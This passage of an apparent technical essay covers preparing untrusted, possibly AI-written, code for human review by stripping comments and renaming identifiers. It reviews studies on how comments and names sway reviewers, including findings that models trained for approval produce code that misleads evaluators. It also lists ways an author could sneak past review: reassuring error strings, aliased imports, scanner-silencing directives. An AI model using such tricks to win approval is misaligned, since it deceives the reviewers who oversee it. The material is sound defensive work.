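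Ryan and colleagues describe an older experiment that did measure errors, in which Albayrak and Davenport gave programmers code with poor naming conventions and indentation. The programmers found fewer of the real defects and reported more defects that didn't exist. If a preparer's stripping or renaming leaves code looking bad, it may therefore get a worse review, even though nothing in it is misleading any more.

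The most detailed of the group's studies found no effect of comments. Alarcon and colleagues (the 2020 team) recruited 51 programmers who knew C and showed each of them five bug fixes, with the code before and after each fix side by side. Half of the participants saw code with comments in its header, and half saw it without them. The researchers told some participants that the fixes came from "Bill", an experienced programmer, and others that they came from GenProg, a program that fixes bugs by recombining pieces of existing code. Participants rated each fix and said whether they would use it.

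Header comments made no significant difference to participants' trust in the repairs or their willingness to use them, but the source of the repairs did. All the repairs passed their tests, yet participants rated Bill's at 5.02 on a seven-point scale and GenProg's at 3.95. The estimated chance that they would use a repair was 76% for Bill's and 41% for GenProg's.

Alarcon and colleagues give several reasons why the comments may not have mattered. The comments described the whole program and had nothing to do with the repair. They were the same before and after it, so participants had no reason to attribute them to Bill or GenProg. The changes were only a few lines long, and participants may never have read the header. With about 13 people in each of the four groups, the study may also have been too small to detect anything but a large effect.

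One of the five repairs did show a large difference, but the researchers left it out of the analysis. All the participants who saw Bill's version of it without comments said they would use it, compared with about 35% of those who saw it with comments. The researchers attributed the perfect score to how small the change was, which may explain that score but doesn't explain why so few people accepted the version with comments. A single repair tested on such small groups is weak evidence, but if anything, it suggests that comments make people more critical.

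Labels partly explain the preference for Bill, since participants trusted him more before they had seen any code. They can't explain all of it, because the two sets of repairs differed, and GenProg's often look odd to people. In an earlier study that Alarcon and colleagues cite, every repair came from GenProg, but some participants believed that a human had written them. Their trust in the supposed human fell as they read, while trust in GenProg held steady. A good name seems to raise expectations, and reviewers then judge code more harshly if it doesn't meet them. GenProg predates today's language models, so these figures provide little evidence of how reviewers now treat code from an AI system.

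Reviewers also differ in how willing they are to accept code. Ryan and colleagues asked 73 experienced programmers whether they would reuse each of 18 pieces of Java code. The programmers' general tendency to trust others made no difference to their answers. As the researchers had predicted, those less inclined to suspect bad intentions were more willing to reuse the code. Contrary to the prediction, so were those more inclined to think hard about possible explanations. An organisation that chooses suspicious reviewers might get fewer approvals, but the study doesn't show that it would catch more defects.

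### Feeling helped and being helped

Programmers like comments, whether or not comments improve their judgement. In *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow Posts*, Figl, Kirchner and colleagues (2025) had 91 people rate answers on an imitation of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Participants found code with comments significantly more helpful than code without, whether the comments were in a block or beside individual lines. Novices preferred blocks.

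Ratings like these are a poor guide to whether comments work. It Will Never Work in Theory's review *Commenting source code* (2021) quotes Nielebock and colleagues' finding that the 277 programmers in their experiment saw a more positive effect from comments than the measurements showed. The incomplete comments in the postcondition experiment also raised confidence without improving accuracy. If a preparer asks reviewers which version of an artifact they prefer, the reviewers will probably want the comments back, but the preparer will learn little about which version they review better.

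*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* cites an experiment by Li, Treude and Turel (2026) as evidence that comments can make programmers more likely to adopt AI-written code. Adopting code is closer to approving it than rating it helpful is, but adoption is a mistake only if the code doesn't work.

Eye-tracking could show whether reviewers read the comments, and Alarcon and colleagues recommended it after their null result. In *The effect of comments on program comprehension*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 20 computer science students, but they were studying comprehension rather than trust. Ryan and colleagues mention earlier eye-tracking research in which programmers who scanned the code for longer before looking closely were better at finding defects. A docstring that leads readers to settle on an interpretation early could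 interfere with that initial scan, though this is a guess.

Relying heavily on any one of these experiments would be unwise. Chin and Holmes (2026) point out in *Put The "Code" Back In "Code Comprehension Study"* that studies of what makes code understandable often contradict each other, even when they use similar methods or data. Most use short, artificial programs, a single language, and small samples of students. Several of the experiments on trust share some of these weaknesses, although more of them recruited working programmers.

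### What optimising for approval could add

In all of these experiments, the comments came from researchers with no stake in the verdict. An untrusted author can try different wordings and keep the one that works. Even without better wording, repeated attempts help. If each review of a defective artifact had an independent 51% chance of approving it, as in the postcondition experiment, an author who could submit it three times to different reviewers would get it through with probability

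1 − 0.49³ ≈ 0.88.

Real reviews are not independent, because reviewers will probably reject an easily spotted bug every time. But the author also learns from each rejection and can reword whatever the reviewer objected to.

Training an AI system on approval automates this process. The best-known evidence that such training makes reviewers worse is still the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues. On programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after its training, the evaluators' false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten evaluators did worse, but with so few people the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

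Training rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, not for their comments or names, so this is evidence of misleading programs rather than persuasive prose. After training, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions, more complicated control flow, and fewer of the obvious slips that evaluators looked for first. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on testing instead. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but failed the evaluators' first test.

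If a preparer had stripped every comment and replaced every name, the evaluators would still have faced the same tangled logic and weak tests. If anything, the experiment suggests that an author under pressure to win approval can get it without relying on prose.

The other half of the study is closer to persuasion by prose. The model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and the reward came from models trained on human judgements. Evaluators' false acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that in this half the model rarely saw enough of the text to answer. A model that can't find the right answer can gain little except by sounding right, so the result may apply more to tasks that are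 too hard for the model than to training on approval in general.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness, and those models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. Whoever trains the model that writes the code therefore has some control over the problem through the choice of reward, but a reviewer who receives code from someone else's model usually doesn't.

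To measure the effect of optimised comments, researchers would have to keep a set of defective programs fixed and let training change only the comments and names, with a reward for approval. They could then compare the false acceptance rates with the original wording, the optimised wording and no prose. The postcondition experiment kept the code fixed but didn't optimise the comments, while Wen and colleagues optimised the programs but didn't reward the prose. Neither experiment measured how many bad approvals would be prevented by removing the author's prose.

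## Removing comments and docstrings

A preparer may decide to strip an artifact without knowing how many bad approvals its comments would cause, because stripping is cheap and a machine can confirm that the program still does the same thing. Simply deleting everything after a comment marker isn't safe. In Python, `#` starts a comment, but it can also appear inside a string, as in the colour code `"#ff0000"`. The language's own parser can tell the two apart, so a safer procedure starts from that:

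1. Parse the file into a syntax tree. Python's standard parser drops the comments at this point.
2. Delete the docstrings, which stay in the tree because Python keeps them while the program runs. If a function has no other content, insert `pass`, a statement that does nothing.
3. Print the tree as a new file.
4. Parse the author's file and the new file, and confirm that the two trees match apart from the docstrings and any inserted `pass`.

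In step 2, the tool should delete every statement that consists only of a string, not just docstrings. Python treats a string as a docstring only if it is the first statement in a function, class or module. If an author writes two strings in a row and the tool deletes only the first, the second becomes the new docstring. A string on its own line further down does nothing, so an author can use it as a comment. The comparison in step 4 should also ignore all of these statements.

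If the trees match, the program behaves as before unless it reads its own docstrings, source text or line numbers. Printing the code from the tree also standardises the layout, as a formatter would.

### Comments that a machine uses

Some comments and docstrings do a job, and a preparer has to deal with them before stripping the rest.

| Kind | Example | Effect of deleting it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
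| Compiler directive | `//go:build linux` | Go may compile a file on the wrong system | Keep it exactly as it is |
| Linter or scanner directive | `# noqa`, `# nosec` | Warnings that the author silenced come back | Delete it, rerun the tool and show the reviewer the warnings |
| Type comment | `# type: list[int]` | The type checker has less to go on | Convert it to an ordinary type annotation |
| Licence notice | A copyright header | Distributing the file may breach the licence | Keep it, after comparing it with the standard text |
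| Example that doubles as a test | Docstring lines starting with `>>>` | The test disappears without any failure | Move it to a test file |
| Docstring that the program uses | Help text for a command | The help disappears, or the program stops working | Keep it and label it as the author's text |

In Go, a comment directly above the line `import "C"` can hold C code, which Go compiles into the program. The Python library docopt uses a program's usage text, which programmers usually put in a docstring, to work out which command-line options the program accepts. A preparer can't always tell by looking whether a comment or docstring affects how the program runs, so it makes sense to run the full set of tests on the stripped copy too.

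Scanner directives deserve particular suspicion because an untrusted author can use them to hide flaws. For example, `# nosec` makes Bandit, a security scanner for Python, ignore a line. Many directives also allow free text, as in `# nosec - input already validated`. A preparer who has to keep a directive should still remove the explanation after it.

The preparer must also decide which version the organisation will keep. If a reviewer approves the stripped copy but the organisation stores the original, later programmers will rely on comments that nobody reviewed. The organisation could instead store the stripped version, or add new comments from a source it trusts.

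### Prose inside strings

Stripping leaves string literals in place, including error messages, because the program may need them. An author who expects the comments to disappear can therefore move the reassurance into a message:

```python
raise RuntimeError("unreachable: signature already verified")
```

Comparing the trees won't reveal this, because the string is part of the program. The preparer could replace such messages with labels like `MSG_1` in the reviewer's copy and list the originals separately. Somebody still has to read the list, since an error message can mislead users or expose a password.

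Labels are a bad idea for strings that the program acts on, such as database queries and shell commands, because the defect may be inside one of them. When a preparer can't tell whether a string affects what the program does, the reviewer needs to see it.

### Comprehension with and without comments

Researchers have tested since the 1970s whether comments help people understand code, with conflicting results. They have measured perceived readability (how readable people say the code is) and comprehension (how well people perform on a task, such as answering questions about the code).

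Börstler and Paech (2016), in *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in Software Readability and Comprehension*, gave 104 students Java code with good comments, bad comments or no comments. The students rated the code with good comments as the most readable and the code without comments as the least readable. Börstler and Paech also measured comprehension with a cloze test, in which the students filled in missing pieces of the code, and comments made no significant difference to the results.

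A 2024 replication by Sampaio and Sampaio found that comments made a significant difference to comprehension, unlike in the original study. FORRT's *The Role of Method Chains and Comments in Software Readability and Comprehension*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, therefore classes it as a failed replication. According to Chin and Holmes, the comments improved comprehension but not perceived readability.

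The older experiments produced conflicting results about when comments help. In 1981, Woodfield and two colleagues divided one program into modules in four ways, prepared each version with and without comments, and gave 48 programmers a 20-question quiz. Those who had comments answered more questions correctly. In their review of ten earlier experiments, Nielebock and colleagues add that the comments helped with the modular versions but not with the version written as a single block.

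Tenny found the opposite in 1988. Comments helped his 148 students only when the program was a single block. His earlier experiment, with 81 students, had found only a marginally significant benefit. In 1996, Takang and colleagues gave 89 students a longer program of about 250 lines. Comments improved their answers to questions about it but not their ratings of its readability.

Most of these participants were students. The few results for professionals suggest a smaller benefit, although the studies differ too much for a firm comparison. Nielebock and colleagues report that a 1978 experiment found comments made no difference to 36 professionals modifying Fortran programs. They also report a later experiment with 12 professionals and 18 students, in which the professionals tended to ignore comments while the students valued them. Their own study had 277 participants, mostly professionals,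 who overestimated how much comments helped them. These participants used, extended or repaired Java methods of fewer than 30 lines, and only 66 finished every task.

Comments may also have helped them so little because of the names in the code. Chin and Holmes point out that the commented code had deliberately uninformative names, while the uncommented code had good ones, so that both versions would offer similar information. If so, the experiment suggests that good names can make up for missing comments, but not that readers can do without both, as they would have to after stripping and neutral renaming.

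Short exercises may also understate how much comments help reviewers of real software. Chin and Holmes examined 604,000 methods from 49 large projects and found comments mainly on long, complex methods that were hard to read. They didn't observe anyone reading the code, but if programmers put comments where readers need them, removing them will do the most harm where reviewers already struggle. An experienced reviewer can probably work out what a function as short as `token_ok` does almost as easily without comments.

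### When comments and code disagree

Stripping removes outdated comments, which tend to accompany bugs. In *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024) studied eight Java projects of the Apache Software Foundation. They sampled bug-introducing changes and other changes, and compared the methods in each with versions up to a week older. A version of GPT-3.5 judged whether the comment above each method matched the new code. The odds that a method came from a bug-introducing change were 1.52 times as high when its comment didn't match. When the researchers went back two weeks instead of one, the odds ratio fell to 1.14.

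The strength of this association is uncertain. In one project the one-week figure was 0.72, meaning mismatched comments were less common in the changes that introduced bugs. A second set of one-week totals in the paper gives about 1.42 for all the projects together. The researchers had no correct answers to check GPT-3.5's judgements of these comments against, so they inspected its explanations instead.

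Even a strong correlation would not show that the comments caused the bugs. A programmer in a hurry may forget to update a comment and also make a mistake in the code. The bug can also create the mismatch, because the study compared each comment with the code after the change. Suppose `token_ok` was correct until somebody changed `and` to `or`. The docstring would no longer match the code, so the study would count a mismatched comment in a bug-introducing change, although the docstring had misled nobody.

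Radmanesh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a tool called iComment compared comments about locks and function calls with the code in Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache. It found 60 mismatches. In 33 of them, the comment was correct and the code was wrong. The other 27 were bad comments, and two outdated comments in Mozilla had led to new bugs. Removing the comments before a review would have prevented the bad ones from misleading anyone, but it would also have removed a clue to each of the 33 bugs.

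Reviewers could keep some of those clues by judging the stripped code first, recording a verdict, and then checking the original comments for contradictions with the code. This order stops the comments from shaping the reviewer's first impression, but none of these experiments tested it, and an untrusted author will leave fewer contradictions to find than an honest one.

### Losing the intent

When comments are removed, the hardest information to replace is whatever the code itself didn't contain. Comments can record the intent and also the rationale, the author's reasons for doing something in a particular way. For example, the `0 <=` in `token_ok` rejects any token dated in the future. This could be a precaution against forged dates, or an oversight that will lock users out whenever two servers' clocks differ by a second. A reviewer can't tell which from the code alone, though a comment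 could have explained it.

Programmers who review AI-written code already complain about having to guess its intent. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract claims from a sample of 3,100 web articles and Reddit threads, and used the results to build a theory of how AI affects code review. One of its concepts is "code opacity", which means that code has no design rationale because no human formed the intent behind it. One programmer wrote, "One reason AI-generated code is harder to review is that you're reconstructing intent." According to the theory, opacity slows reviewers down and reduces their motivation. It also makes them less effective even when they try hard, because they don't know what to compare the code with.

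More reviewers are probably running into this problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in a sample of GitHub projects, the share of merged AI-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026.

Stripping could make human-written code just as opaque. Less may be lost with AI-written code. Reviewers complain that its intent is missing even though many models comment heavily, which suggests that the comments often don't explain it. According to the theory, polished code also leads reviewers to look less closely, which is a reason to strip comments. Comments presumably add to the polish, though tidy names and structure would remain.

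All of this evidence comes from what programmers write online, and nobody measured their reviews. Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as a proposal for others to test, and warn that their sources over-represent vocal early adopters and companies with something to sell. An AI system may also have written some of the complaints. But the point about effectiveness doesn't depend on how common the complaint is, because a reviewer who doesn't know what the code is for has no basis for calling it wrong.

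### `token_ok` without its docstring

After stripping, the example from the first section looks like this:

```python
def token_ok(token, now, max_age=3600):
    is_fresh = 0 <= now - token.issued_at <= max_age
    is_signed = verify_signature(token)
    return is_fresh or is_signed
```

The faulty `or` is easier to notice without the false reassurance, but the only written requirement that a token pass both checks is gone too.

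A reviewer who knows some security would probably guess this, since checking signatures achieves little if a fresh token can get in without one. Guessing doesn't work for rules that are somebody's choice. Suppose the last line of a pricing function were `return is_member or is_large_order`. The shop may have meant to give a discount to all members and on all large orders, or only to members who place large orders. Both policies are sensible, so programming experience wouldn't tell a reviewer which one the shop had chosen.

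The reviewer therefore has to get the requirement from whoever asked for the code. For `token_ok`, one sentence from the company that runs the web service would be enough: "Accept a token only if it carries our signature and is at most an hour old." A reviewer who starts from that sentence can work out that the function must reject a fresh token with no signature, and then see that it accepts one.

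The preparer should pass on the requester's own words, not the author's summary, because a summary that changed "and" to "or" would match the defective code. If the requester never wrote the requirement down, the preparer needs to ask for it before sending out the stripped file.

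## Replacing identifiers with neutral names

Stripping comments from `token_ok` leaves the author's names in place, and a name like `is_signed` can mislead a reviewer as easily as a comment can. Neutral renaming replaces it with a placeholder like `v2`, so the reviewer has to read the code to find out what the variable holds. This makes the review slower and sometimes makes the code harder to understand, so whoever prepares the code needs to choose which names to replace.

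### Renaming without changing behaviour

A simple find-and-replace isn't safe. Replacing `now` throughout a file would also change the word `unknown` and any error message that contains "now". As Unison's *The big idea* explains, a tool first has to convert the text to a syntax tree that respects the language's scoping rules. Only then can it tell which occurrences refer to the thing being renamed, and which merely contain the same letters in a string, a comment or the name of something else. A safe procedure has four steps:

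1. Parse the file and resolve the scopes, which means working out which definition each name refers to. Two functions can each have a variable called `result`, and renaming one should leave the other alone.
2. Separate the names that the author introduced from those that belong to the programming language, its libraries or code that already existed.
3. Give each of the author's names an unused placeholder and change every reference to match. If the tool numbers the placeholders in order of appearance, the author can't hide a message in the choice of names.
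4. Print the new file and confirm that it equals the original up to renaming.

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure to test how much language models depend on names. Its tool, Face/Off, renames functions and variables to `func0`, `var0` and so on. It leaves external names alone, because the code that defines them may not be available, and skips names that could affect what the program does at runtime. The tool failed on some samples, which the researchers finished by hand.

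In step 2, an untrusted author can make their own code look like a library's. Python lets a programmer rename a function while importing it:

```python
from helpers import always_true as verify_signature
```

An author can rename a function to `verify_signature` when importing it, and a tool that trusts every imported name would keep that name. The preparer's tool should trace the import to its source and use the original name, or a placeholder if the author also wrote the source module. Resolving scopes also reveals when an author has redefined a familiar function, such as Python's `len`.

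The check in step 4 must verify the renaming as well as compare the two trees with names ignored. Suppose the tool mistakenly renamed both `is_fresh` and `is_signed` to `v1`. The last line would become `return v1 or v1`, which has the same shape as the original but a different meaning. The check must therefore confirm that each original variable has exactly one placeholder, that no two variables in the same scope share one, and that every name outside the renaming is unchanged.

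### Names that matter while a program runs

Some names affect a program's behaviour, and a tool can't always find every place that depends on them.

Attributes are the most common example. To evaluate `token.issued_at`, Python looks up `issued_at` on whatever object `token` refers to at run time. A renaming tool often can't determine that object's class in advance, or therefore which definition to change. Parameters cause trouble when other code passes them by name. If another file calls `token_ok(t, now, max_age=600)`, renaming `max_age` breaks the call unless the tool also changes that file.

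Reflection, in which a running program inspects or looks up its own parts, makes renaming harder. If `event` is "login", the expression `getattr(handler, "on_" + event)` looks up `on_login`, but a search for that name would not find this line. Programs also keep names in strings, such as the keys of data they exchange with other programs. Renaming a `user_id` field could change the key `"user_id"` that a library generates from it, and another company's software may rely on that key. Testing tools such as pytest can also identify test functions by the prefix `test_` in their names.

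The cautious choice is to keep all of these names unchanged and run the tests on the renamed copy. The organisation can give that copy to the reviewer, keep a table that links each placeholder to its original name, and still deploy the original.

### Choosing placeholders

A preparer could replace the author's names in several ways. Here is the last line of `token_ok` under four schemes:

| Scheme | Last line | What the reader learns from the name |
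|---|---|---|
| Single letters | `return d or e` | Nothing |
| Role and number | `return local1 or local2` | These are local variables, not parameters |
| Type and number | `return bool1 or bool2` | Each is true or false |
| No names | `return %1 or %0` | How recently the program introduced each one |

Placeholders that show an identifier's role or type give the reader some information without repeating the author's claims. The tool can read the role from the syntax tree. In a language like Python, a program can run even if its type annotations are false, so the preparer should use a type checker's findings instead of copying the annotations.

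The last scheme adapts *de Bruijn indices*, which logicians and programming-language researchers use to write functions without variable names. Each index is the number of enclosing variables to skip, counting outwards from the nearest. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (2021) gives the example of a function that takes x, then y, and returns x + y\*7. Without names, its body becomes %1 + %0\*7, where %0 is the nearest variable, y, and %1 is the next one out, x. Renaming x and y doesn't change this version.

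De Bruijn indices are good for checking a renaming by machine. *Hashing Modulo Context-Sensitive α-Equivalence* (2024) relies on the fact that two expressions that are equal up to renaming become identical when written this way, provided they use no variables defined outside them. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* points out that for fragments that do use outside variables, the comparison can fail in both directions. The same outside variable might be %1 in one fragment and %2 in another that sits deeper in the program, so equal fragments look different. Two fragments can also use %1 for different variables, and so look equal when they aren't. A tool should therefore compare whole functions and track any names they take from outside.

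People would find this notation hard to read for the same reason, since one variable can have several numbers within a single function. Reviewers need each variable to keep the same placeholder wherever it appears.

Placeholders like `v1` and `v2` also look alike, and a reader might mix them up. Al Madi and Zang, in *Would a Rose by any Other Name Smell as Sweet?*, tested similar names on 43 computer science students, 12 of them in a pilot. The students debugged programs that differed only in one pair of names. In the pilot, one program used either `i` and `j` or `row` and `column`. Only 33% of students given `i` and `j` fixed the bug, compared with 66% of those given `row` and `column`, but with so few students the difference was far from significant (p = 0.56). Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because `row` and `column` are more informative than `i` and `j` as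 well as less alike. The main experiment also found no significant differences. A preparer can easily avoid the risk by using placeholders that differ in more than one character.

### Storing code without its names

The programming language Unison stores names separately from code. It keeps a program in a database instead of text files and shows names as text only when someone reads or edits the code. The database identifies each definition by a *hash*, a short fingerprint that is calculated from data and will almost certainly differ if the data changes. Unison calculates the hash from the definition's structure, leaving out all names.

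*The big idea* illustrates this with a function called `increment`, which adds 1 to a number `n`. Before calculating the hash, Unison replaces `n` with a numbered position, `#arg1`, and replaces the addition function with that function's own hash. Renaming `increment` to `decrement` would not change its hash. If two functions have the same hash, a reviewer knows that they differ at most in their names. For ordinary files, step 4 of the renaming procedure has to establish this.

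The hash also covers everything a function depends on. If an author changed the addition function, its hash would change, and so would the hash of `increment`. A reviewer who approves a hash has therefore approved an exact piece of code. Approving a *name* is less safe, because people can change which hash a name refers to in Unison. After a review, someone could make `verify_signature` refer to a different function.

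Names still matter for some types. By default, Unison identifies a type by its name. This is useful because a length in feet and a length in metres can both be a single number, and a program should not mix them up. If the programmer marks types as `structural`, Unison treats those with the same structure as the same type. Unison's *Unique types* gives `Optional` and `Maybe` as an example.

Unison shows a reviewer the names stored in the database, and an untrusted author may have chosen them. But a preparer could give the reviewer different names without any risk of changing the code, which is harder to guarantee with text files. Few reviewers will have this option, because most software is written in other languages.

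### How much names help people find defects

Several experiments have measured how much harder code is to understand when its names are less informative. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, in *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, asked 72 professional C# developers to find one defect in each of six 15-line functions. Three of the defects were semantic, meaning the code ran but did the wrong thing, and three were syntax errors such as a missing bracket. Each developer saw functions whose identifiers were ordinary words, abbreviations or single letters.

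The developers found about 19% more semantic defects per minute when the names were words than when they were abbreviations or letters. The median time was 84 seconds with words, 99 with abbreviations and 100 with letters. Words differed significantly from the other two (p = 0.004), but abbreviations and letters did not differ significantly from each other. The choice of names did not significantly affect how quickly the developers found syntax errors, which they could spot without understanding the code.

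These figures probably understate how much renaming hinders a reviewer. In the experiment, a comment above every function described its purpose and what each variable meant, so a developer who saw `e` could look up that it meant "result". A preparer who strips comments as well as renaming variables removes that help. The developers also knew that each function contained a defect, whereas a reviewer usually doesn't know whether there is one and can stop looking too early. The researchers excluded anyone who failed to find a defect in three attempts, so the experiment measured how fast people found defects, not how many they missed.

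Hofmeister and colleagues illustrate the problem with a login function much like `token_ok`. The function should compare the username and password with the stored ones, but it compares the password with the stored *username*. The mistake looks wrong straight away when it is written `password == user`, but not when letters replace the words and it becomes `p == u1`. Code-checking tools can help when the names are lost. The function fetches the stored password but never uses it, and many tools warn about an unused variable whatever it is called. They would give no such warning for `token_ok`, which uses both of its variables.

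*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) compared short but meaningful names with more descriptive ones, such as `input` with `notConverted` for the same parameter. The 88 student and professional Java programmers found semantic defects about 29.5 seconds, or 14%, faster with the descriptive names. The result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and the number of failed attempts did not change.

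The benefit was clearer among people with at least seven years of programming experience, who took 160 seconds on average with descriptive names and 208 with short ones. Less experienced participants were about 12 seconds faster with descriptive names, which could easily be chance. Renaming may therefore slow experienced reviewers more, though the researchers caution that they tested each group separately and can't say whether the effect differs between them.

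One of their programs shows why library names should stay. It converts names such as `text_in_notation` to `textInNotation`, but calls a function that lower-cases the first letter of each word instead of the one that capitalises it. Descriptive names make the mistake visible in the line where it happens. With neutral names, that line would be something like `v3 += f3(v2[v4])`, and the reviewer would have to look up `f3`, where they would find Java's own `toLowerCase`, whose name still describes what it does.

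### When the original names mislead

Replacing names can help if the originals were bad. Avidan and Feitelson, in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked 9 professional developers to explain what six methods from widely used Java libraries did. They always replaced the method's name with `xxx`. For some methods, a developer saw the original variable names from the start. For others, the developer first saw single letters, and the experimenter later revealed the names of the parameters (a method's inputs) and of its local variables, in random order.

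The original names made a large difference for three of the methods. Developers took 2 to 7 minutes to explain a method that finds the first match for any of several pieces of text if they had the original names from the start, and 12.5 to 22 minutes if they began with letters. Nobody correctly explained any of the three from the letters alone. For a method that reverses part of an array, all six developers who began with letters overlooked that the end position was exclusive, even though the code subtracted 1 from it. They noticed when the experimenter revealed the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`.

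In the other three methods, the original names gave no significant advantage, and in two of them they misled people. One of these two methods replaces individual characters in a text, for example every "a" with "x" and every "b" with "y". Its parameters are called `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, and two of the four developers who saw these names from the start concluded that it replaced one whole string with another. Everyone who began with letters as names got it right. The other method shortens text by cutting out its middle, and a variable with a name like "target string" holds a number. One developer with the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another got it wrong, while everyone who began with letters got it right.

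The researchers had not chosen these methods for their bad names, and the original programmers presumably didn't mean to mislead anyone. If honest names in popular libraries can mislead developers, an author who *wants* to mislead them should be able to do so at least as well. With only nine developers and six methods, the study can't show how common such names are. The developers who began with letters could also see names later, so they may have succeeded because they examined the code before the names, not because they did without names.

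### Fifty students predicting what code will do

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, deliberately included misleading names in the code they tested. Obfuscation means making code harder to understand without changing what it does, usually to protect it from copying. The researchers gave 50 computer science undergraduates 12 questions each. For each question, the students read a short Python or JavaScript function and worked out its output for a given input. They had 75 minutes and could use pencil and paper, but could not run the code.

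Every function came in five versions, and each student saw at most one of them. The first kept the original variable names. The second had meaningless names, and the third had misleading ones. The fourth kept the original names but tangled the order of execution, and the fifth had both tangled execution and meaningless names.

Students answered 40.46% of questions correctly with the original variable names. The score was 1.78 percentage points lower with meaningless names and 2.44 lower with misleading names. It was 6.31 points lower with a tangled order of execution, and 9.37 lower when that was combined with meaningless names. Students took about 140 seconds on average with the original code and about a minute longer with the obfuscated versions.

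The small average drops hide opposite results in the two languages:

| Variable names | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 64 (37.5%) | 29 of 67 (43.3%) | 40.5% |
| Meaningless | 31 of 59 (52.5%) | 10 of 47 (21.3%) | 38.7% |
| Misleading | 30 of 60 (50.0%) | 16 of 61 (26.2%) | 38.0% |

Meaningless names halved the score in JavaScript but raised it by 15 points in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged wrong guesses, and that students traced the code more carefully without those names. However, the researchers used different functions and a different renaming tool for each language.

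Chance could explain much of this. Assuming the answers are independent, the margin of error on the 1.78-point drop is about 12.5 points either way, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or gain, and the study doesn't show that renaming is almost harmless. By the same rough calculation, the fall in JavaScript is probably real, but the rise in Python might not be.

The researchers gave every function a name like `myFunct` in all versions except the misleading one, including the "original", because a name such as `bubblesort` would have let students answer without reading the code. The comparison therefore leaves out the names that may help most, and a preparer who also replaces function names could do more damage than these figures suggest.

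The researchers drew the misleading names at random from a large collection of other programs, though all the names in one function came from the same subject area. A function originally called `fibfib`, which computes a number sequence, became `smoothArea`, and its input `n` became `_lastNSecs`. These names have so little to do with the code that a student might well notice and stop trusting them. With misleading names, correct answers tended to take longer than wrong ones, which is consistent with the successful students ignoring the names and tracing the code. The study didn't test plausible misleading names, which an author trying to get a bad login check approved would choose.

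The students' task, predicting an output, is also only part of a review. A reviewer of `token_ok` first has to think of the case of a fresh token with no signature and know whether the function should accept it, and then has to predict whether it does.

Language models have a similar weakness. Shen and colleagues found that models generally did worse at tasks such as summarising code when names were missing or misleading, and often described what misleading names suggested instead of what the code did. The larger models they tested, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are old, and newer ones may do better. If a preparer wants a model to write new names, it still makes sense to replace the author's names before giving the model the code.

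### `token_ok` with neutral names

If a preparer replaces everything that the author named, the stripped function becomes:

```python
def f1(p1, p2, p3=3600):
    v1 = 0 <= p2 - p1.issued_at <= p3
    v2 = verify_signature(p1)
    return v1 or v2
```

The reviewer can still tell from `verify_signature` that `v2` is the result of a signature check, and `issued_at` and `3600` suggest that `v1` relates to age. Given the requester's rule that a token must be both signed and recent, the reviewer can match each condition to a variable and see that `or` should be `and`. This takes more steps, because the reviewer has to guess that `p2` is the current time and then remember what `v1` and `v2` stand for when reading the last line.

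Without that rule, a reviewer who reads `return is_fresh or is_signed` might still wonder why a fresh token doesn't need a signature, but changing the line to `return v1 or v2` would remove the names that prompt the question.

Renaming makes this particular review harder because `is_fresh` and `is_signed` were accurate names. Now suppose that the author had written this instead:

```python
is_signed = token.signature is not None
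```

This line only checks that the token *has* a signature, which anyone could have made up, but the variable's name makes it look as if the line verifies the signature. With a neutral name, the line becomes `v2 = p1.signature is not None`, and a reviewer looking for where the function verifies the signature won't find it. Renaming is more useful against a false name than against a wrong operator, but a preparer doesn't know in advance which kind of defect the code has, if any.

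### Which names to keep

Once the tool has undone any import aliases, names from the language and its libraries are worth keeping, because the author didn't choose them and the reviewer can look them up. So are names from the organisation's existing code and names that the requester specified. If the web service already calls a function named `token_ok`, hiding that name would only make it harder to see where the function fits. Any other function that the author wrote should get a placeholder, even if its name looks like a library's. Renaming the author's `verify_signature` to `f2` would prompt the reviewer to read its code.

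Whether to replace parameter names is harder to decide. In 79% of cases, the developers in Avidan and Feitelson's study said that parameter names had helped them more than the names of local variables, but the parameters `searchChars` and `replaceChars` also caused some of the worst misunderstandings. The preparer can avoid this dilemma by taking parameter names from the request or from whoever will call the function. The names `token`, `now` and `max_age` only identify what the caller passes in, which a reviewer can check against the calls.

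Local names that claim something has been checked, such as `is_signed`, `validated` or `safe_path`, are the best ones to replace. An untrusted author gains most from making such a claim falsely, and the code that would prove or disprove it is usually nearby. This rule is a judgement from the experiments above, none of which tested it directly. For `token_ok`, it gives:

```python
def token_ok(token, now, max_age=3600):
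    v1 = 0 <= now - token.issued_at <= max_age
    v2 = verify_signature(token)
    return v1 or v2
```

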